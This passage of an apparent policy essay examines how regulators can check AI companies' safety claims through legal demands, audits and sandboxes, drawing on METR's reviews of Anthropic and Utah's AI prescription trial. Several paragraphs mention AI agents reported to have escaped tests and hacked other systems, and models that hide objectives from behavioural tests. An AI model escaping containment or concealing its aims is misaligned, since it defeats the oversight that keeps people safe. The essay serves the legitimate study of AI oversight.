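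Observers disagree about whether the FTC will be too soft or too harsh. Gold (2026), in *FTC advancing on its AI safety probe*, noted doubts about how deep the probe will go, given the Trump administration's light touch on regulation. Anthropic told prospective investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thought the demand for testimony appeared to confirm this. But Anthropic has an interest in that interpretation, and OpenAI received its demand for documents on the same day as Anthropic. Still, a government that used such demands to punish its critics would discourage true warnings as well as false ones. Publishing the criteria for choosing which companies receive demands would make it harder to use them as punishment.

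### The European Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. The Commission normally starts by requesting documents. If those are not enough, it can examine the model itself through a programming interface or the source code, or appoint independent experts to do so.

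The fines also apply to developers who give the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The Commission does not have to prove that anybody lied, because carelessness is enough. But it may ask only for what it needs to check compliance with the Act, so it could not demand a company's data just to test an argument against a new bill.

A dispute has already begun over whether the Act covers tests that companies run internally. The Next Web reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, after AI agents from both companies had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argued that the Act did not apply, because it exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations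 of both companies as early as that month.

The lawyers have a reasonable argument about models that were still unreleased when they escaped. The exemption does not cover tests in "real-world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and an escape is not planned. The better reply is that other parts of the Act clearly apply before release. For example, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold for the most demanding duties, which can happen during training. A company that sells a model in the EU must also assess the model's most serious risks, so the Commission can presumably ask about earlier tests. On this reading, the exemption protects little more than models that never reach the European market.

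If the courts read it more broadly, regulators would lose some of the best evidence for judging safety objections. For example, a company that says delaying its model's release would cause deaths should have internal tests of what the model can do.

### Reports, whistleblowers and false statements

California's SB 53 requires developers to report incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of their models. The law forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

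New York's RAISE Act also penalises false statements. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version legislators first passed, which Salib (2025) defended in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, set the maximum for later violations at $30 million.

Most safety objections fall outside these bans. SB 53 would probably cover a developer's claim that delaying its model was pointless because the model could not help anyone make a biological weapon, since that is a statement about catastrophic risk. It would not cover a claim that a privacy rule would stop the developer from catching fraud. A company accused of lying in a lobbying letter would also invoke the First Amendment, and might succeed.

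Whistleblowers can make lies easier to detect. Suppose five employees know that a statement is false, and each independently has a 10% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 41%. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who report serious dangers or violations of the law, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. But it protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so it doesn't cover an anti-fraud engineer who knows that the company's lobbyists are exaggerating. RAISE has no comparable section, so employees in New York have to rely on the state's general labour law.

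### Could the fines deter a false claim?

The table shows how large a gain from a false claim each maximum fine could deter, calculated by multiplying the fine by the chance of detection. The calculation assumes that the law covers the claim and that the company commits one violation. For the AI Act, it uses a hypothetical company with a turnover of €20 billion.

| Law | Maximum fine | Largest gain deterred at a 10% chance of detection | Largest gain deterred if detection is certain |
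|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | $100,000 | $1 million |
| RAISE, first violation | $1 million | $100,000 | $1 million |
| RAISE, later violations | $3 million | $300,000 | $3 million |
| RAISE as first passed, later violations | $30 million | $3 million | $30 million |
| EU AI Act | €600 million | €60 million | €600 million |

If getting a rule dropped is worth $50 million to a company, neither state's fine would deter it from lying, even if the attorney general caught every lie. The $30 million fine in New York's original bill would also have been too small. The European fine could be large enough, but it applies only to false answers to the Commission's questions, and a company can lobby against a bill without answering any of them.

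The state fines work better against neglect. If an incident report costs $50,000 to prepare and the state has a 10% chance of noticing that it is missing, a $1 million fine means that skipping the report costs $100,000 on average, twice as much as preparing it. A company may also fear other losses more than the fine. If it lies in the prospectus for a share sale, for example, investors can sue for their losses, which could be far more than $1 million.

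Regulators can also reduce the gain by granting exemptions that last one year and that the company can renew only with evidence. If the $50 million is spread evenly over ten years, each one-year exemption is worth $5 million. At a 10% chance of detection, a penalty of just over $50 million would then be enough, a tenth of what a permanent exemption requires.

### Trade secrets and technical staff

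SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the documents they publish. They must keep the full version for five years and, as far as they safely can, describe what they removed and why. Courts can also decide what deserves protection. In February 2025, the court in the Apple case rejected some of Apple's requests for confidential treatment, according to FSFE's history of the case.

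If a company shows its evidence only to a regulator, rivals and independent researchers can't point out flaws in it. This can also cause legal trouble for the regulator. The Fifth Circuit criticised the EPA for revealing one of its main methods of estimating exposure to asbestos only after the hearings had ended, when nobody could challenge it. An agency that relies on a company's confidential data should therefore publish at least a summary and the method behind it, early enough for others to respond.

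Documents are also of little use to an agency that can't understand them. One critic of RAISE argued that New York's attorney general would have too few resources and would use them badly. Salib replied that every regulator has limited resources, so the argument would count against any law. His reply is a good reason not to reject RAISE, but the attorney general will still need people who can read a model evaluation. Agencies can hire outside experts, as the EPA did for brakes, but they must then take the findings seriously.

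Regulators can also ask for less evidence. If an agency demands everything a company has on fraud detection, the company may send a million pages, which could take the agency's few engineers a year to review. Under a narrower request, the bank that objected to deleting payment records would only have to hand over the results, data and code from its two test runs, and one statistician could check them in a few days.

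## What can an independent audit settle?

A company can be legally required to hand over documents, and an independent auditor can then check whether they support its claim. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than company accounts or food supply chains, and proposes regular audits of the leading developers. Auditors have so far mostly examined whether AI models are dangerous, but they could similarly examine a company's claim that a rule is dangerous.

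### Testing a claim in five steps

Suppose a privacy bill would require an AI developer to delete users' conversations after 30 days. The developer objects that it needs to keep them for a year to catch people planning cyberattacks.

The auditor first turns this objection into a claim that evidence could disprove. "We need old conversations for security" is too vague, because a single useful conversation would make it true. After discussion, the company commits to the claim that a 30-day limit would have made it miss at least 20% of the accounts it banned last year for planning attacks.

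Next, before anyone opens the records, the auditor and the company write down what result would refute the claim. They also agree on what counts as a miss, since the company might otherwise count accounts it would have banned a week later. Settling this early stops either side from changing the test to suit the result. Matthew Blais could make treated furniture look safe partly because he was free to rely on a chair his colleagues had discarded as an outlier.

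Third, the auditor needs access to the full list of banned accounts, the conversations that led to the bans and the software that detected the accounts. She can work on the company's premises so that users' conversations never leave the building.

If the company banned 2,000 accounts, the auditor might then draw 200 at random and rerun the software on them, using only the last 30 days of conversations. If it misses 12, or 6%, the true share is probably between 3% and 9%, allowing for chance, so the company's claim of 20% is false. The sample has to be random because about 120 of the 2,000 accounts needed older records, and if the company had picked the 200 itself, it could have included all 120 and reported a share of 60%.

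Finally, she reports the answer, how she chose the sample and anything the company refused to show her. Her result refutes the company's figure, but the bill would still let about 120 attackers a year escape. That estimate is much more useful to a regulator than the original objection.

### Which of the four conditions an audit can reach

An audit is most useful for testing the second condition, that the activity reduces harm. The auditor in this example has measured how much old conversations help, but she would also need to know how many of the 120 attackers would have hurt anyone.

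An auditor can also settle part of the first condition. Only a lawyer can work out what the bill forbids, but she can find out whether the company's engineers really search old conversations for attackers, and whether the company already deletes those conversations for some other reason.

On the third condition, she can test a narrower change if somebody proposes one. For example, she could rerun the software with older conversations only from accounts it had already marked as suspicious. If it then missed 1 account in 200 instead of 12 in 200, an exemption for those accounts would give the company nearly all the benefit it wanted. But a company that wants full repeal has little reason to suggest a narrower change, so the regulator should suggest one.

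An audit cannot settle most of the fourth condition. The bill prevents harm to users, and much of the evidence about that harm lies outside the company. An auditor can estimate how likely thieves are to steal the conversations, but cannot determine how many leaked medical secrets would be as bad as one attack on a hospital.

### The Gujarat experiment

The auditor in this example wanted to find the truth, but real auditors also want to be hired again, usually by the company they are auditing. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in Gujarat, India.

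Since 1996, Gujarat had required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants and sent a report to the factory and the state's pollution board. The safeguards were strong on paper. Auditors had to requalify every two years, could not audit one factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for inaccurate reports.

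*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that before the experiment, the board, the auditors and the factories all considered the audits unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably saving money by skipping some measurements.

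Together with the board, Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of the 473 factories that needed audits in two industrial regions and changed the system for them. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random, and paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Technical staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their figures matched these re-checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000. The other factories kept hiring and paying their own auditors.

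Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. For particles in smoke, the auditors had reported 7% of these factories as over the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors were making up figures that would show compliance without attracting attention.

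Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the new one, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the change.

The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely readings vary. The drop was concentrated among the dirtiest factories, which had the most to lose from an honest report because the board reserved its harshest penalties for them.

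Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Without re-checks, a factory could bribe an auditor it had not chosen. Without random assignment, auditors would still want a reputation for leniency because it would help them get hired. The old safeguards had not overcome that incentive.

### How much of this applies to AI?

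Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and more wanted to take part than Duflo and colleagues needed. It also had legal limits on pollution and standard ways of measuring it, so two honest people who tested the same chimney would get similar results.

Few organisations can audit a frontier AI developer, and they have no agreed standard for deciding, for example, whether a company monitors its models well enough. Assigning auditors at random achieves little if there are only three and one is much better than the others. A second audit proves less if two competent auditors could reasonably disagree.

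But a government could still charge developers a fee and use it to pay the auditors, even if there were only a few of them. Re-checks would also work for narrow factual claims. A second auditor who drew another 200 banned accounts should get a result close to 6%, and if she got 25%, the regulator would know that something had gone wrong.

To protect independence, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships, work on standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. These safeguards resemble the ones that failed in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies. Judging by Gujarat, this is probably the more important reform. Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations, including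 METR and Apollo Research, that could get more business from it.

The proposal also includes four "AI Assurance Levels" for how much confidence readers can place in an audit. At the first level, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly describe one system. Brundage and colleagues considered this the best of existing practice in January 2026 and recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI. At the second level, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach this level soon. At the fourth and highest level, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. The third and fourth levels are not feasible yet.

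For the developer with the banned accounts, a first-level audit might confirm that the company had added up its figures correctly. A second-level auditor could draw the sample herself and question the engineers, but she could not completely rule out that the company had removed some accounts from the list before she arrived. This risk matters most when a company has a lot to gain. A regulator could respond by interviewing former employees or by making any exemption temporary.

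Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to include its assumptions and to lapse when they stop being true. If the developer replaces its detection software in March, a result from January may no longer apply.

### Claims that testing can't verify

Most tests of AI models are behavioural, meaning testers give a model tasks and record what it does. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that such tests can settle some claims but not others. Behavioural tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability or measure how often it makes a certain kind of mistake. They can't show that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that hides its objective during tests produces the same results as one that has none.

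A clean test result can't distinguish a model that always hides its objective from one with no hidden objective, so in Milgrom's terms it is neutral news about which one is being tested. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that half of such models would conceal it in every test while the other half would reveal it. After a clean result, the chance falls to about 5%, and further tests of the same kind won't reduce it.

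Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check under similar conditions, or if the evidence doesn't support the conclusion people draw from it. A fragile claim may still be true. They also compare the access that AI laws and guidelines seem to assume with the access outside evaluators usually get. They find a gap for at least some claims in all seven of their main examples, and California's SB 53 has one of the widest.

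Seth and Sankarapu would fill part of the gap by examining what happens inside a model. A "linear probe", for instance, is a simple program that checks a model's internal activity for a particular pattern. In one set of experiments they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But deception may be rare in ordinary use. If 100 out of 100,000 responses were deceptive, a probe that caught 95 of them would also flag about 1,000 honest ones. Seth and Sankarapu accept that such methods are not yet mature enough to verify that a model has no hidden objectives. Outside evaluators also seldom get the access needed to use them.

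Whether an audit can settle a company's safety objection depends on what the company claims. An auditor can test whether old conversations help to catch attackers by examining records and software. But she can't yet confirm that a model is trustworthy enough to make a waiting period pointless, because an untrustworthy model could hide the evidence.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work on Anthropic shows what an outside review of an AI company's safety claims can achieve. In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its models, including misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

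Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misalignment into eight numbered claims, so a reviewer can accept one and reject another. One of the claims is that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour in general and that Anthropic has not noticed.

In October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the argument. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They could check the company's reasoning but could not draw their own sample of its records. Anthropic had given METR more information for its earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), including written answers and interviews with staff.

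The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July. But they thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. That reason will weaken as the models improve. The reviewers also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

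Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes in response to the company's comments and kept all their conclusions. Readers still can't see all the evidence behind those conclusions, because Anthropic left some examples from the internal report out of the public version. Those examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which outsiders would not have known without the review.

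In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", and criticised the survey's small sample and wording. It still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Based on Anthropic's report alone, it would probably have disagreed. A regulator with a similar result should accept the company's claim but not the company's evidence for it, and should be slower to trust the next claim that relies on the same kind of survey.

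### Evaluators inside the company

In a September 2026 essay calling for slower AI development, Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic permanently and compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The next month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was receiving "employee-like access". Six METR employees got company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

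In its first major assessment under closer access, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for just over eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

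The team could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In August the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate but left out most of the doubt. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, and also found it plausible that those models had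 already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

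Anthropic's reason is plausible, but it does not justify withholding the evidence from a regulator that can keep it confidential. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted report while giving the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. That would be the right arrangement for a safety objection, because a company that wants a rule changed should not decide which evidence the regulator sees.

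SE Gyges (2026) answers "No" to the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts staff from AI labs. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few people for the job, and that Anthropic can take away whatever authority it has given METR.

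Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it for money. METR took no payment for the assessment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models, which METR mostly used for data analysis. This removes the fee that auditors received under the old system in Gujarat, but that system's other problems remain, because Anthropic still chose its evaluator and nobody re-checks METR's work.

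METR's record is a better answer to the worry about its friendship with Anthropic. It has publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate more than once, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to do. A friendly auditor's criticism is also stronger evidence than its approval. If an auditor approves 95% of a company's true claims and 60% of its false ones, and a regulator initially thinks a claim has a 30% chance of being true, the auditor's approval should raise that chance to only about 40%, while criticism should lower it to about 5%. Regulators should therefore give more weight to METR's complaints about Anthropic's methods than to its agreement that the risk is low.

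SE Gyges is right that METR lacks the authority of a government supervisor, and METR's honesty can't make up for that. Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisors. Ending access publicly would hurt the company, which gives METR some protection. But a company could also keep its evaluators and quietly give them less information.

Using more than one evaluator would help. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and has held early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests would let a second evaluator check the first one's results, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

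METR has also worked with several companies at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. The companies approved which private information METR could disclose. Joint studies like this could be particularly useful for testing safety objections. If four developers all say they need old conversations to catch attackers, an auditor could run the same test at each of them and see whether any already catches attackers without those conversations.

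### The new audit requirements

Companies will soon have less choice about whether to use an auditor. In September 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose voluntary commitments include working with outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

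Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the companies have to hire auditors. Six large companies will also be looking for auditors at the same time, in a field that has few. Some may hire firms that know a lot about auditing but little about AI, and the companies can choose whichever firm they expect to be most lenient.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first American state law to require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). SB 53 and RAISE rely mainly on what companies report about themselves. The Illinois requirement answers part of SE Gyges's objection, because a company can't cancel an audit that the law requires. But if each developer hires and pays its own auditor, Illinois could get the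 kind of reports that Gujarat got before the experiment. Before 2028, the state could set up a central fund and a programme of re-checks.

Congress could still override state laws like this one. Anthropic shared a draft federal bill with Congress, and the draft later leaked. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes it as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, a proposed federal law, that is stronger in some ways and weaker in others. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic's version would be better than no new law, because it would displace so much state law. Amodei has accepted that the company could have handled the draft better. On audits, any such bill should require verification at least as independent as the verification it would replace. A single national system could be better than several state ones, especially while auditors are scarce, but only if companies can't choose lenient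 auditors or end an auditor's access.

An auditor who checks a company's safety plan may not examine what its lobbyists say about a privacy bill. A regulator who wants to know whether the bill would let attackers escape has to add that question to the auditor's instructions. This adds little to the cost of the audit once the auditor has access to the records.

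## What can a regulatory sandbox settle?

An auditor can only examine what a company has already done. If a rule forbids an activity, there are no records to show whether the activity would have made people safer. A regulatory sandbox could provide that evidence, because the regulator can lift the rule for a few firms and observe the results. But governments have mostly built sandboxes to help new products reach the market, and few have designed one that could show whether a rule does harm.

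### From application to exit

Utah runs a sandbox for AI products, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* explains how a health care company enters it. The company first talks to the office informally, then submits a proposal of 2 to 10 pages. If the office is interested, the company writes a longer proposal, typically 20 to 50 pages, and outside experts in medicine, technology and public health assess the risks. The office then tries to make the product fail and negotiates an agreement with the company.

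The agency that enforces the rule must also sign the agreement, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The first term lasts up to 12 months, and the office may grant two extensions of a year each. The company reports every month, and by the end of the eleventh month it can ask for more time or for a permanent change in the law. When the agreement ends, the old rule applies again.

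The application is useful even if no trial follows. The company has to name the rule that blocks its product, and the agency that enforces the rule may reply that the rule allows the product. That reply would settle whether the rule stops the activity, which is the first condition for a safety objection.

### What researchers measured in Britain

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, opened the first regulatory sandbox in 2016. Firms test new products on a limited number of real customers under the FCA's supervision, and the FCA can waive or adapt some of its rules for them. Governments have since set up another 72 sandboxes for financial technology, according to World Bank data cited in PYMNTS's *Inside the UK's Regulatory Sandbox*.

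*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, by Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, examines whether the British scheme helped firms raise money. A revised version, *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (Bank for International Settlements, 2020), compares firms that entered the sandbox with similar firms that did not. Those that entered raised about 15% more capital, and their chance of raising any rose by 50%. They were also more likely to survive and took out more patents. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) found some benefits for other firms too.

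None of these results shows whether customers were safer. A lender can attract investors and stay in business for years while selling people loans they can't repay.

Cornelli and colleagues suggest that firms raised the extra money because investors treat admission as a sign of quality. Small and young firms gained most, and firms that entered drew more first-time and foreign investors, who would otherwise have known little about them. A company may therefore want to enter a sandbox for the publicity, whether or not it believes the rule does harm. Utah deals with this by forbidding participants to mention their agreement in advertising without permission.

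### The AI schemes

Article 57 of the EU's AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one AI sandbox. The original deadline was August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved it to 2 August 2027, according to the law firm VdA. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026) reports that only one of the 27 member states had a working sandbox in July 2026.

Participants in the European sandboxes must still obey the AI Act, but authorities won't fine them for breaches if they follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. Because the Act's rules still apply, the sandboxes can't show what would happen without those rules. The main exception is Article 59, which lets developers in a sandbox reuse personal data collected for another purpose if they are building certain systems in the public interest, such as for health or public safety. A regulator could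 use this exception to test a claim that privacy rules make AI less safe.

Each European trial ends with a report, which the public can read only if the company and the authority both agree. The published reports will therefore probably look better than the unpublished ones.

In the United States, the law firm Hooper Lundy lists Texas, Arizona and Delaware among the states with sandboxes. The Texas scheme began in January 2026 and lets companies test AI for up to 36 months without some of the licences they would otherwise need. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let AI developers obtain waivers from federal rules for up to ten years. That is much longer than most tests need, and a company could build its whole business on the waiver before anyone judged the results. The British government's AI Growth Lab, proposed in October 2025, would temporarily relax rules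 in sectors such as health care and transport.

| Scheme | What it relaxes | What firms report | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU sandboxes | Fines under the AI Act and some limits on reusing data | Whatever the plan for each trial requires | Final reports if both sides agree, and yearly summaries by the authorities |
| Utah | State rules named in each agreement | Monthly figures on performance, complaints and known harm | The agreements and periodic results |
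| Texas | State licences and similar permissions | Quarterly figures on performance, risks and users' views | A yearly report to the legislature |
| SANDBOX Act (proposed) | Federal rules | Benefits, risks and harmful incidents | Yearly reports to Congress |
| AI Growth Lab (proposed) | Rules in chosen sectors, except for basic protections such as consumer rights | Left open in the proposal | Left open in the proposal |

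None of the three laws already in force requires a comparison with similar people or firms outside the sandbox.

### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

In October 2025 Utah agreed to let Doctronic, a health technology company, use AI to renew prescriptions. Doctronic's argument was partly about safety, because patients who can't get a renewal may go without medicine they need. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, co-founder Matt Pavelle said that Americans' failure to take their medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year. He attributed about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription. But his examples included people who can't afford their medicine, and a faster renewal won't help them.

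The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) notes that even under the old rule, a Utah pharmacist can give a patient an emergency refill without the prescriber's permission, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. Extending that power might be a narrower way to get some of the same benefit.

Under the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties have signed although it is titled a draft, the state will not enforce certain licensing and telehealth rules against the AI's renewals. The AI may renew only about 190 approved drugs, and may not start a treatment or change a dose. Patients can still sue, but in May 2026 the office found that Doctronic's terms of service denied all liability for malpractice and capped each claim at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed removing the denial and lifting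 the cap for renewals. This would also protect the trial's evidence, because regulators can learn about harm from lawsuits.

The agreement has three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews it afterwards. Doctors then check a sample of 5 to 10% each month. The office later tightened the first phase, so that each group of drugs must reach 250 prescriptions before it can move to the second.

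In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter recommending that the trial be suspended immediately. They complained that they had learned of the agreement late. The Utah Department of Commerce refused to suspend the trial because doctors were still reviewing every renewal (*DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That was a good reason to let the trial continue, but it also meant that the trial had not yet tested renewal without a doctor, which is what the rule forbids.

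Doctronic's results for the first five months look good. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the company's doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two approved.

The 97% figure is biased upward because the second doctor reviewed only the recommendations that the first had not approved. Out of 100 recommendations, the first doctor approved 91 and the second approved about six more. Nobody checked whether a second doctor would have rejected some of the 91.

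The doctors also judged each case on what the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem it had not asked about. The office acknowledges in its memorandum that pharmacy records omit laboratory results and new diagnoses, such as kidney disease, that can make a renewal unsafe. But it points out that ordinary renewals are often no better informed, since busy doctors approve many requests with little review. The office is right that the AI should be compared with existing practice, including its faults. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another, which is more informative than the 91% alone.

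Agreement between doctors and software doesn't show that patients are healthier. About three months into the trial, the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefit, because the office had scheduled most measures of benefit for later phases. Utah has nevertheless kept expanding the programme. In October, Vaidya (2026) reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that the state had approved three more trials, which could eventually let AI provide care plans and medicines without human review.

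### What would make it a real test?

To find out whether AI renewals protect patients, Utah would need to compare patients who get them with similar patients who don't. Suppose 1,000 people ask for an AI renewal. The office chooses 500 at random to get one, and the other 500 renew in the ordinary way. If 20% of the ordinary group and 14% of the AI group run out of medicine within six months, the AI probably lowered the share by 1 to 11 percentage points, allowing for chance. The people who aren't chosen are no worse off than they would have been without a trial.

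Choosing by lot matters because volunteers differ from other patients. Suppose volunteers are unusually organised, so that only 10% of them would run out of medicine however they renewed, compared with 20% of other patients. A regulator who compared the two groups would conclude that the AI had halved the share of patients who run out, even if it had helped nobody. The office acknowledges "an unknown self-selection bias in users" in its memorandum and relies on monitoring to correct it, but monitoring won't do so without a suitable comparison group.

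Companies also volunteer for sandboxes, and careful ones are more likely to invite a regulator to watch them. But a permanent change in the law would cover their careless competitors as well.

A company being watched also has good reason to behave better than it will later. In 31% of the cases where Doctronic's AI declined to renew a prescription, reviewing doctors thought it was too cautious. Adam Oskowitz, the company's other co-founder, said it could "tune the system" to approve more. That might help patients, but the adjusted system would carry different risks, so results from the cautious one would no longer be a reliable guide. The regulator should repeat the test after such changes and make unannounced checks after the trial, as the engineering colleges did with Gujarat's auditors.

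The regulator and the company should also decide in advance which outcomes matter and what result would count as failure. Doctronic's agreement lists benchmarks such as approval rates, agreement with doctors, speed and customer satisfaction, but sets no passing scores. The office says its clinical trials ordinarily must reach a numeric rate of agreement with doctors before they advance. None of the listed benchmarks measures patients' health, though Doctronic must separately report any harm it learns of. During the trial, the office and the company agreed to collect safety data first and evidence of benefit later. That order was sensible, but being able to change the measurements midway also lets them postpone one that might produce unfavorable results.

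Most of the early data came from Doctronic. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, praised the trial's safeguards but noted that the state had no plans for an independent evaluation, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The office has since started one. It could get even better evidence from pharmacy data on missed refills and hospital data on admissions.

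An outside evaluator would also help because the office isn't neutral. The legislature told it to encourage innovation as well as protect the public, and officials who run an experiment can become attached to it. When the office decided in May not to require access to patients' full medical records, one of its reasons was the value of the data the trial would produce.

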